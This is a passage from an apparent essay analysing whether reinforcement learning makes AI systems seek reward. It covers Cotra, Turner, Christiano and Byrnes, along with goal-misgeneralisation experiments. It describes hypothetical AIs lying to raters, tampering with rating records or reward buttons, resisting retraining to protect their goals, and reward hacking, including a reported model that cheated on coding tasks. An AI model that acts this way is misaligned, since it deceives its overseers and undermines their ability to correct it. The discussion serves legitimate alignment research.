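One of Cotra's reasons does concern the record itself. If Magma discovers that Alex lied in an earlier episode, it may replace that episode's reward with a large negative one. The *Appendices* argue that Alex would probably learn to avoid only the lies that people might later discover. Alex would then aim for the reward on record after all revisions.

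Suppose a successful lie earns 1, honest work earns 0.6, and Magma changes the reward for a discovered lie to −10. If the chance of discovery is p, the lie's expected final reward is 1 − 11p. This exceeds 0.6 only when p is below about 3.6%. An agent that cared only about what the rater first entered would lie no matter how likely later discovery was.

Corrections also make a reward-seeker look further ahead. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training would penalise a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, so an audit a month later can lengthen the episode by a month.

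This is a good reason to expect the model's idea of reward to settle on the final record rather than the rater's first entry. It doesn't favour the record over the rater's opinion in the long run, because an audit that lowers the number will usually lower the opinion too. The model also may not value the number for its own sake. Cotra notes that a model with a lasting aim, such as discovering the secrets of the universe, would also want a high final reward, because developers would then be more likely to create models like it.

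Successful tampering would make the recorded rating differ from both the rater's entry and the rater's opinion. If Alex changed the rating page even once, as an experiment, the false thumbs-up would reinforce whatever had led it to try, even though the rater had clicked thumbs-down and thought the work poor. Cotra considers this more speculative than subtle manipulation of the raters, because opportunities may be rare and people would punish tampering they discovered. Alex would also have to change the copy used for the training update, because changing only the log would not reinforce the behavior.

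Ngo and colleagues argue that training tends to favour goals that explain many rewards in a simple way. "Get a high number on record" fits every task Alex has done, while "write correct code" fits only the programming ones. "Please the rater" comes close, but it doesn't cover tasks that a game engine or test suite scores. But they add that training can reinforce a goal that doesn't correlate perfectly with reward. A policy could learn to please raters, with narrow exceptions for the remaining tasks, without adopting the more general goal.

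Cotra also questions whether task goals would have the head start that *Reward is not the optimization target* attributes to them. Alex would have read many reinforcement learning papers before receiving its first reward, so she thinks it might start maximising reward almost immediately. But knowing what reward is doesn't make a model want it, and the papers would have taught Alex about raters' judgments as well as stored numbers.

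In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes the kind of experiment that could change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She would want many such predictions to succeed in different domains. Her reason is that she thinks anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of maximising reward. She doubted that experiments on the models of 2022 would change her views much, since those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the game.

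## A robot rewarded for putting away trash, and the button that trains it

Turner's case against the correlation argument begins with a learner that, unlike Cotra's imagined model, knows nothing about reinforcement learning before its first reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a person trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts trash in a trash can, and each press triggers an update to the robot's policy. The person can press the button by mistake or overlook trash the robot picked up, so button presses predict the updates better than putting away trash does. If the correlation argument is right, a clever enough robot should come to care about the button, but Turner expects it to keep caring mainly about trash and to have at most a weaker interest in reward.

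### What a press of the button strengthens

Suppose the robot sees a crushed can, picks it up and drops it in the bin. To do this, its network has to compute whether the object is trash, where it is and how to move the arm. The person then presses the button, and the update makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. Turner expects many of these updates to build up rules of thumb, such as "start grabbing when trash is detected near the middle of the camera image". The network can learn this rule without any information about the button.

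Thoughts about reward can get stronger in the same way, if the agent already has them. Turner imagines going out for pizza with friends. If the diner is thinking about the friends and the food, the brain's reward signal after the first bite strengthens those thoughts. If the diner is instead thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the signal strengthens that thought, and the diner will act for the sake of reward more often. But this diner also has to think about where the pizza shop is, so the signal strengthens some ordinary thoughts too.

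Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, questioned this step in the discussion under the essay. If training can only build on what a network is already thinking, he asked, how did GPT-3 get from statistical associations between words to their meanings? Turner answered that text prediction gives the network more exact guidance, because the training data contain the correct next word, but he accepted that his wording had been wrong. He had originally written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he changed this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which allows for updates that create new computations.

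Turner still thinks updates most easily build on concepts the agent already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. He gave Christiano the example of an agent that earns reward by reaching the exit of a maze. The updates strengthen moving right when the exit is on the right, but not when there is a wall there, so the network has to learn to tell exits from walls. It doesn't have to learn anything about a memory register in the training computer, even if the number in that register predicts every update perfectly.

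This is a good account of what the network must learn, provided that exits and walls explain all the differences in reward. If a fault in the scoring program also affects the reward in one corner of the maze, the agent can gain something by learning about the scoring.

### The blue wall

An obvious objection is that early in training the robot might think "putting this away will bring reward", and the next button press would strengthen that thought. Turner replies that a robot in a room with blue walls might equally think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", and the press would strengthen that thought too. Nobody expects robots to become obsessed with blue walls, so he asks why we should expect the thought about reward.

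This is a fair question for a network that starts with random weights, because it would have to learn either thought. Calling the signal "reward" makes one of them seem more natural than it is. Turner suggests the term "cognition-updater" instead, to avoid suggesting pleasure.

However, the wall is blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about its colour can't help the robot choose between actions, whereas reward depends on which action it takes. If the robot ever began to predict reward more accurately than its idea of a tidy room does, it could use the prediction to choose actions that earn more reward, and training would strengthen the habit. So the comparison explains why thoughts about reward might not appear early on, but it doesn't show that they would remain as unimportant as thoughts about the wall.

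Whether they appear also depends on what the robot can see. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Button Alignment* that a visible button press is an easy target for credit assignment. A robot that watches its trainer press the button could therefore form a goal about the button as early as one about trash. Turner accepts that a robot that happened to hit the button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing the button would do, much as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib.

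Even a robot that wanted the button pressed might not care about anything closer to the training update, such as a wire running from the button through the wall to the training computer. If the robot broke open the wall and connected the wires itself even once, the resulting reward could change its goals by strengthening whatever led it to try. But as long as the button works, wanting it pressed gives the robot no particular reason to do this.

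### Selection for everything that comes with reward

Another argument that training produces reward-seekers doesn't depend on the robot's early thoughts. Training keeps whatever scores well, so it should eventually produce an agent that tries to score well. Turner objects that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions in other cases and, like Cohen's interviewers, cites evolution as a counterexample.

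He also points out that selecting for reward selects for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that pursues reward, one that pursues the goal and one that pursues red things would all take the same actions, get the same rewards and receive equally strong reinforcement. Something other than reward must therefore determine which of them training produces. Researchers have tested small networks in mazes and platform games where a goal and other features coincide in this way.

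Christiano doubted that such coincidences would last. Real reward signals contain errors, and he called a perfect match between reward and the task an extremely strong condition. He argued that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to do the task, and gradient descent will tend to select that approach. He also disputed the comparison with evolution, saying that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren and that further selection would make it stronger.

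Turner answered that Christiano had given a reason to expect reward-seeking but hadn't explained what would cause it. Christiano thought the higher score was itself a strong reason to expect it, even though gradient descent doesn't always find the best policy. They disagree partly about what needs explaining. Turner wants to know how thoughts about reward would get into the network, while Christiano wants to know what would prevent them, given that they would improve its score.

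Turner's essay contains a point in Christiano's favour. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward, but only mazes would strengthen a desire to reach exits. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that a desire for reward is only one of the motives that could produce them.

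### Small gaps that the robot can't avoid

Byrnes took a position between the two. He noted that reward is always perfectly correlated with itself, so a goal of getting reward always matches the training signal. But an agent learns from one experience after another, and if reward and the task match closely in the first few, it might come to want the task done, the reward, or both. Byrnes thought it generally hard to predict which. If the agent comes to want the task done, and by then understands its situation, it can deliberately avoid cases where reward no longer matches the task. He compared this to how he avoids highly addictive drugs.

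The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that this depends on the kind of gaps between reward and the task. He found Byrnes's story plausible if reward almost always matches the task and the only exceptions are dramatic ones, such as seizing control of the reward, because an agent can avoid a few dramatic temptations. But a model trained on human feedback can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the human will rate highest, and it can't avoid that temptation while doing its work.

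Suppose the person with the button judges the room from the doorway. A robot that cleans properly gets a press 98 times out of 100, because a shadow sometimes looks like dirt. A robot that cleans so the room looks clean from the doorway gets a press every time. It gains two extra presses in every hundred attempts for as long as training lasts, without ever having to touch the button.

Byrnes agreed that this favours reward, other things being equal, but said they may not be. Training often includes regularization, extra terms or rules that favour some solutions over others regardless of reward. For example, GRPO can add a penalty when a policy drifts too far from a reference model. If the robot would have to change a great deal to predict the view from the doorway, and the penalty for changing exceeded 0.02 of a press per attempt, training would favour ordinary cleaning. Byrnes thought the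 details would depend on the exact algorithm.

This reply shows that opposing forces can outweigh a small gain, but nobody in the exchange estimated how large those forces are. A fixed penalty protects the task only while the gain is small. The gain may grow as a model gets better at predicting its graders, or as the graders find its work harder to check. How quickly a small advantage could displace an established habit is a separate question.

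In this example, Finnveden's gap is between a clean room and the person's decision to press the button, so the robot learns to influence that decision. It would gain from caring about the stored reward instead of the press only if it also experienced faults such as a broken wire or a bad memory chip, which are presumably much rarer than human misjudgments. Finnveden's argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect some movement from the task towards the grader, but a much weaker reason to expect any movement beyond the grader.

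### Why the robot might leave the button alone

Suppose the robot comes to care about putting away trash before it learns how the button works. It can foresee that pressing the button itself would trigger an update that makes it more likely to press the button again, and that it would then put away less trash. So it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason to protect them. He also suggests that this is usually why people who care about dogs, for instance, don't turn themselves into people who care only about pleasure.

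The robot may still want to control the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the essay, remarked that it would probably want to stop other people from using the button to change its values. This would also be dangerous, but the robot would be seeking power rather than reward.

The evidence from people is mixed. Turner grants that some people care strongly about the brain's reward signal and that many care about it a little. In a footnote, he guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gives no pleasure, though he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. A commenter on Turner's 2025 essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggested that people avoid drugs mostly because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run.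 If so, their restraint is little evidence about whether they are protecting other goals. Christiano thought the human case was weak evidence because human brains appear to do much besides reinforcement learning. For example, reward within a lifetime doesn't seem to explain the fear of death.

Turner's reply to Christiano made the argument about goal protection more precise with an example about fruit. An agent has always received a reward of 1 for eating raspberries, and has come to want them. It then learns that eating a blueberry at the end of a maze would earn a reward of 100. If it eats the blueberry, training will make it want blueberries, and it will eat fewer raspberries in future. Turner argued that an agent that foresees this could decide never to enter the maze.

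Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict a large update from the blueberry has in effect predicted a large reward, and that an agent that plans using predicted rewards would therefore pursue the blueberry. The commenter was confident that EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do this. A defender of Turner replied that even a planning agent may choose between plans using learned values, which needn't match the reward, so the robot could know exactly how much reward a plan would bring and still reject it.

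Protecting a goal could also make the agent eat the blueberry. Earlier work on networks that learn their own goals had predicted that an agent might earn as much reward as possible so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue that goal later. When a reader asked which prediction was right, Byrnes said that they concern different kinds of training. If training scores whole episodes and keeps the best policies, as evolution roughly does, an agent that loves raspberries should score highly so that raspberry-lovers survive. If the agent learns continuously, as a brain does, eating blueberries makes it crave them, so it should stay away from them.

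So an agent can protect a goal by avoiding reward or by pursuing it, depending on how it expects the update to work. An agent that pursues reward to protect its goal would count as a reward-seeker, even though it wants the reward only for the sake of raspberries.

### Actions the agent never tries

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table estimating the future reward available from each state, and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for the states that can follow it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a single reward of 1,000 and takes ten steps to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ now, or about 349. Staying at home for a reward of 1 at every step is worth only 10. After enough updates, the table's estimates favor setting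 off for the drug.

Turner objects that real agents don't meet the conditions for these theorems. An agent that tried every action in every situation would soon destroy itself. Byrnes gave the example of an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. Developers will want an agent that can foresee that this would be a mistake, and the same foresight would let it decide not to try cocaine.

The policy gradient makes the role of exploration easy to calculate. Take a policy with a single weight, the log-odds that the agent enters the maze instead of eating a raspberry, and assume that it always finds the blueberry if it enters. If it enters with probability p, the expected change in the weight from one attempt is

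α × p × (1 − p) × (100 − 1)

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and p at 50%, this is about 2.5, a strong push towards blueberries. If p is one in a million, it falls to about 0.00001. If the agent never enters the maze, it is zero, however large the reward.

The protection is fragile, though. If the baseline is the usual reward of 1, then a blueberry has an advantage of 99, and eating it once would raise the weight by 9.9. The chance of entering the maze would jump from one in a million to about 2%, so the agent would soon enter it again. Clipping the updates would make the jump smaller, but the agent would still have to avoid lapses throughout training.

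Agents can also miss rewards unintentionally. Turner imagines an enormous reward that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, could get only by performing one exact sequence of 300 actions. Even if AlphaStar chose the right action half the time at every step, it would complete the sequence less than once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so in practice training would never reinforce it.

Commenters on Turner's 2025 essay disagreed about how hard it would be for a model to stumble on reward tampering. One had the vague impression that a model in a professional training system would find it really difficult to discover a way to overwrite its reward. Another thought it quite plausible that models would find one. But incomplete exploration helps only with rare opportunities like these. Christiano didn't think it could explain why an agent would learn the task instead of reward when the two differ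 slightly in ordinary work, because the robot in the doorway example collects data on the difference every day.

### Agents that plan

Turner's 2023 note limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE (1992) and its more elaborate descendant, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The essay had already granted that a theoretical agent built to maximise reward would maximise it. The writer Gwern thinks the limit excludes most of the agents that matter, including people and language models.

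One of Gwern's examples is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Its neural network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible moves. Gwern argued that, given enough time, the search reaches the ends of games and corrects the network's mistakes, so the system as a whole does maximise reward. When ahead, such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

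Turner replied that the network learned its estimates from past rewards and may have learned to value something that correlated with them, such as capturing pieces. He would accept Gwern's description if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching directly for reward, but it plays extremely well even without the search. Gwern considered the network a store of shortcuts for the search, and thought the network's errors disappear as the search gets longer.

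Gwern seems right about what an unlimited search would do, but AlphaZero's reward is the result of a game. Its search considers only moves on the board, and none of them can change a number in the training computer's memory. Even a perfect search would therefore make AlphaZero pursue victory, not its stored reward. A planning agent would behave like Cohen's agent only if its model of the world included the equipment that delivers the reward.

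Gwern's other example shows that model-free training can produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left. If the developers stop training it and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left. If they resume training, it slowly unlearns the habit.

Now suppose the developers use a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. They show it its past rewards and switch the levers many times during training. They then freeze its weights and switch the levers again. It chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times, then changes to the right one without any update. REINFORCE can train both networks, so knowing that an algorithm is model-free isn't enough to predict whether the policy it produces will respond to reward.

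This is a serious problem for any argument based on the training algorithm alone. But it doesn't show that the recurrent network pursues reward for its own sake. Gwern notes that the network could be replaced by a very short rule that repeats the last choice if recent rewards exceed a certain total and otherwise switches. That rule uses reward as evidence about which lever to pull, but has no plan to get reward any other way. To learn whether the network has such a plan, we would have to offer it a way to get reward without pulling the rewarded lever.

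Byrnes has argued that some agents would take such an offer. *Self-Dialogue: Do Behaviorist Rewards Make Scheming AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2025) is a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist imagines a machine that gives people cookies for thinking about wispy clouds. Anyone who just wanted the cookies would take them straight from the machine if they could, and never think about clouds again. The pessimist likewise expects an AI to grab its reward button. The optimist objects that language models trained on human feedback don't seem to do this. The pessimist disputes the evidence for that, but admits the danger is less obvious for language models than for an AI that learns like a brain.

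### A model that knows about reward from the start

Most of Turner's examples involve a robot that learns about the world and its training at the same time. A language model, by contrast, has read about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. In his original essay, Turner acknowledges that this changes the starting point in ways he hadn't analysed.

Pretraining on text undermines the argument from the order in which an agent learns concepts. A language model asked to write a median function can consider on its first attempt what the tests will check, and a good score will then strengthen that thought along with the rest. Pretraining also answers the blue-wall question for such models, since text about scoring is common in their training data and predicting the score can help them choose what to write. In a 2025 essay, Turner withdraws the claim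 that reward-seeking thoughts would come too late for training to reinforce them.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a model can know about reward without using the idea when it makes decisions. Suppose it thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts and only about the task in the other 99%. If both ways of thinking earn the same reward on average, the last factor in the formula for the maze is zero, and training doesn't systematically change the proportions. Task-focused thinking then stays more common because it started that way, whichever concept the model learned first. If thinking about the grader earns slightly more reward, training starts to make it more common.

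Turner's point about selection also applies to language models, but only to signals that coincide throughout training. Tests and raters make mistakes, so graders often approve incorrect code or reject correct code. The grader's verdict and the stored reward differ only when something goes wrong in the software. Otherwise, a model whose goal is the verdict receives exactly as much reward as one whose goal is the stored number, so training favors the number over the verdict no more than it favored the button over the trash.

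The argument about goal protection needs the most revision for language models. The robot could stay away from the button, but a language model usually can't choose its training tasks. If it gives a poor answer to avoid a reward, and its other attempts at the task score higher, GRPO will make whatever led to the poor answer less likely. This is closer to the episode-based training in Byrnes's answer than to continuous learning in a brain, so a model that understood its training would have reason to protect its goal by scoring well. Its behaviour in training could then look just like that of a model that wanted reward. The argument also applies to whichever goal comes first. A model that already cared most about its graders' approval would have the same reason to resist later training meant to make it care about the task.

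## Small networks that learned the wrong goal in mazes and platform games

Turner argued that training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If so, something else must determine which of those things an agent comes to pursue. Researchers can study this in simple video games by making two features coincide throughout training, then separating them to see which one the trained network pursues. When a network remains skilful but pursues the wrong feature, they call it goal misgeneralisation.

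### The coin and the cheese

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. The researchers used PPO to train a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

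A running agent sometimes hits a coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels missed the coin much less often.

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner during training helped, but the networks kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

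Kokotajlo points out that several rules would have earned full reward in such training. The mouse could always go for the cheese, go to the top-right region first and then look for the cheese, or go for cheese in that region and avoid it everywhere else. The network learned something like the second rule, although the reward didn't favor it over the others. Kokotajlo concludes that some concepts are easier than others for networks to learn as goals, and that predicting which is still "more an art than a science".

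### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze. The researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so nearby cheese seems to attract the network even when the path to it is long. Kokotajlo's description of an AI that walks right past the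 cheese is therefore too simple for this network, which does go to the cheese in some mazes.

The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes when choosing a move. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, 11 of which tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 grids affected behaviour, the team replaced their contents with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

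Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage of the network often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The control was partial and worked best for squares near the usual route to the top-right corner. On small mazes, the typical probability of each step towards a chosen square was about 0.65 when the team edited one grid and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

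These results fit Turner's account of an agent whose decisions depend on visible features of its task. But the network's only input was an image of the maze, which didn't include its reward, so it couldn't have preferred the reward to the cheese.

### When the features sometimes come apart

The correlation argument is about signals that usually agree but sometimes differ, so the more relevant experiments are those where an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses some reward during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built similar mazes and varied the share of training levels with the cheese away from the corner, from none to 10%. They also trained other networks only on such levels.

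Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, so a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each maze where the cheese is somewhere else. If α is the share of such mazes, the mouse's average loss is at most α, or 0.01 per maze when α is 1%. Standard training kept producing corner-seekers until α reached about 10%. In another maze task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough to make the mouse follow the cheese instead of the dish, so the 2% result in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

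This puts rough numbers on the disagreement between Byrnes and Finnveden. The robot that cleaned for the view from the doorway gained 0.02 of a button press per attempt, and in the corner maze a gain of that size wasn't enough to displace the easier goal. Software faults that make the stored reward differ from a grader's verdict are presumably rarer than either of these cases, so a network like these could finish training with its goal still tied to the verdict. But training for much longer made the networks slightly more robust in the dish maze, so some of these wrong goals might eventually disappear.

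Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy: training the agent repeatedly on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. A corner-seeking mouse therefore gets more and more practice on mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked with α at 1%. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games even with α at 0.001%. A version that estimated regret from past attempts did worse than standard training in a game with keys and chests.

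How much training concentrates on the cases where two signals disagree therefore matters more than how common those cases are overall. The method relies on the reward being correct in the rare cases. If a grader were wrong in those cases, an agent doing honest work would have high regret there, and the method would push it harder towards pleasing the grader.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

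Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the wrong goal because that goal depends on simpler features, or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward. Their game with keys and chests illustrates the second reason. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and it needs a key to open each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it then usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

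*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result in a game where apples give reward and shields only protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone.

We can't tell how easily an agent will learn a feature from how simple that feature looks to a person. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually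 had more influence than colour, with crosses the strongest feature and black the weakest. How easily an agent learns a feature evidently depends on the images and the network.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Most of the agents trained on two goals in succession, and the first affected what they learned from the second. If both goals were crosses, for example, the agent came to value crosses more, and it valued the new colour much less than it would have if the shape had also been new. This is probably because an agent that already heads for crosses succeeds from the start of the second stage, so it learns little about colour from the updates. This supports a modest version of Turner's argument from the order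 of learning, since an established goal can limit the learning of a later one that would earn the same reward. Brown and Young predicted much of this behaviour by simulating how a few numbers, representing the value of each feature, would change during training.

CoinRun also provides a small test of whether agents pursue signals closer to the training update. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates future reward and helps set the advantage used to update the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that their critic gave high values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. A policy seeking whatever the critic valued should have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The policy had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value, even though the two shared most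 of a network.

### Agents that could see their score

None of the agents so far received its reward as an input, except for whatever the images revealed. Some other games show a score on the screen, and *Sonic the Hedgehog* also shows a timer. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a *Sonic* agent, rewarded for moving right, that relied heavily on the score and timer. An agent that saw only this display could still reach the same reward in training. Blacking out the display improved performance on new levels by 10%. The agent was apparently using it to tell how far it had got and which move came next, which doesn't require it to want a higher score.

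In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the score shown to an agent playing the Atari game *Amidar*. The agent played worse, and how much worse depended on how they changed the score. This shows that the displayed score affected the agent's choices, but not that the agent valued the score, because an agent that only used it to track how far the game had progressed would also play worse.

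Even networks trained to predict reward don't always use a visible score. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that a reward model for the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the score changes immediately, relied on changes in the score's pixels. In *Breakout*, where the timing of the score change is less convenient, the reward model relied on the ball instead.

Shah and colleagues give the clearest case of an agent ignoring a reward it could see. They studied an agent, built by another team, that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It got a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere, and it received its past reward as an input. In training, a partner often showed it the correct order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new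 partner despite repeated negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

So making reward visible isn't enough to make it the agent's goal. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had no need to check the partner against the reward. The agent also had a separate training objective of predicting the partner's location, which made the partner easier to learn about. And the agent could raise the reward display only by visiting spheres, so we don't know whether it would have used another way if there had been one.

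Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents something close to that option. The task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents earned a bonus for relieving three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. They could observe these needs as numbers, and some agents had an extra action that reset all three to zero and gave the bonus immediately. Using this action is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

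These agents were bad at getting reward, so their behavior does not confirm the correlation argument. An episode that never reaches the goal can earn a total bonus of at most 0.75. In the mazes Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. Agents that pursued reward competently would have done both, but these still chose among their seven actions almost at random.

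Part of the reason may be that the reset removed the bonuses that would have taught the agents the task. An agent acting at random resets its needs about every seven steps. At the slower of the two rates Metoyer tested, each need grows by 1/160 per step, so it reaches about 0.04 between resets. The bonus for relieving a need is the square of that need, so picking up the key then earns about 0.002, compared with at least 0.25 for the first pick-up without resets. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents learned the task in every run.

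### The missing test

A direct test would show an agent its reward during training and then make the displayed reward disagree with the original task. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Throughout training, the agent sees its reward from the previous step and has a memory so that it can track the total. The researchers then change what the displayed reward responds to. An agent that has learned the original goal itself should keep pursuing it or become confused, while one that has learned to get its goal from the display should follow the new reward.

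But following the new display wouldn't show that the agent wants a high number. Like Gwern's recurrent network, the agent might be using the display only as evidence about what to do.

Kokotajlo suggests an example that separates these possibilities better. Suppose an AI trains on thousands of computer games, many of which show a score, and later does office work over Slack, a messaging service. If someone added a shiny score counter to its workspace, a desire to make the number go up might distract the AI from its work. Langosco and colleagues saw a crude version of this in a game that shows an agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed there.

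To turn Kokotajlo's example into an experiment, researchers could train an agent on many games with a visible score that always matches its reward. They would then freeze its weights and give it a new task, with a counter that it could raise by doing something useless. An agent that left the task to raise the counter would be pursuing the displayed number. To test whether it cared about the stored reward, they would also have to let it raise the stored number without changing the counter. Only an agent that knew the stored number existed would have a reason to do so, and nothing suggests that any of these small networks knew about it. Language models can know that such a number exists. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers showed them their reward after each attempt, but such models have usually read about rewards before they receive any.

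## A coding agent trained on test results and a reward model's score

A language model can know that its training software stores a reward, so we can ask whether training would lead it to care about that number. In December 2025 Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed a way to compare the possible answers in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen notes that people who disagree about what AIs will want often give the same kind of reason, which is that an AI with the motivation they predict would behave in ways that training reinforces. Mallen puts all these motivations on one diagram of causes and effects and asks which ones training would favour.

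### Reading motivations off a causal graph

Mallen's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects its actions. A pattern is influential if removing it would greatly change what the model does. A motivation is a pattern that makes the model more likely to take actions it expects to bring about some result. Mallen defines motivation broadly enough to include a tendency to close every open bracket.

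The graph covers one training episode of the coding agent described earlier. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the program it writes, from the program to the tests passed and the reward model's score, and from both to the reward. The reward determines the update, and the update determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have in deployment, when people use the model. Another arrow runs from the reward to a copy in the log, which has no outgoing arrows. A final arrow runs from influence in deployment to whatever the model could use that influence for, such as making paperclips, the traditional example of an arbitrary long-term goal.

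To see how strongly training favours a motivation, we work out what a model with that motivation would do, then follow the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment. Often it is enough to look at how the result the model pursues is causally related to influence. If the result leads to influence and the model is good at getting it, pursuing it will usually increase the motivation's influence. If the result is a consequence of influence, as the paperclips are, a model that understands its training will seek influence as a means to it. If the result only shares a cause with influence, whether pursuing it increases the motivation's influence depends on how the model pursues it.

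### One goal or several

In this graph, actions affect influence only through reward, so a model that always got the most reward available would also get the most influence. A model that wants to write correct code can get less of both. Suppose again that one of the ten tests for the median function is wrong, and that the reward model gives an extra 0.2 for long comments. Three models with different motivations might then behave as follows.

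| What the model wants | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | 9 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The highest possible reward | 10 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| To pass correct tests, satisfy wrong tests when they occur, and write long comments | 10 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The model in the last row has what Mallen calls a kludge, a collection of motivations that together earn the maximum reward. None of these motivations is about reward, but training favours the collection as much as it favours reward-seeking. Each can be limited to certain situations. Mallen cites a model that Anthropic researchers trained, which cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

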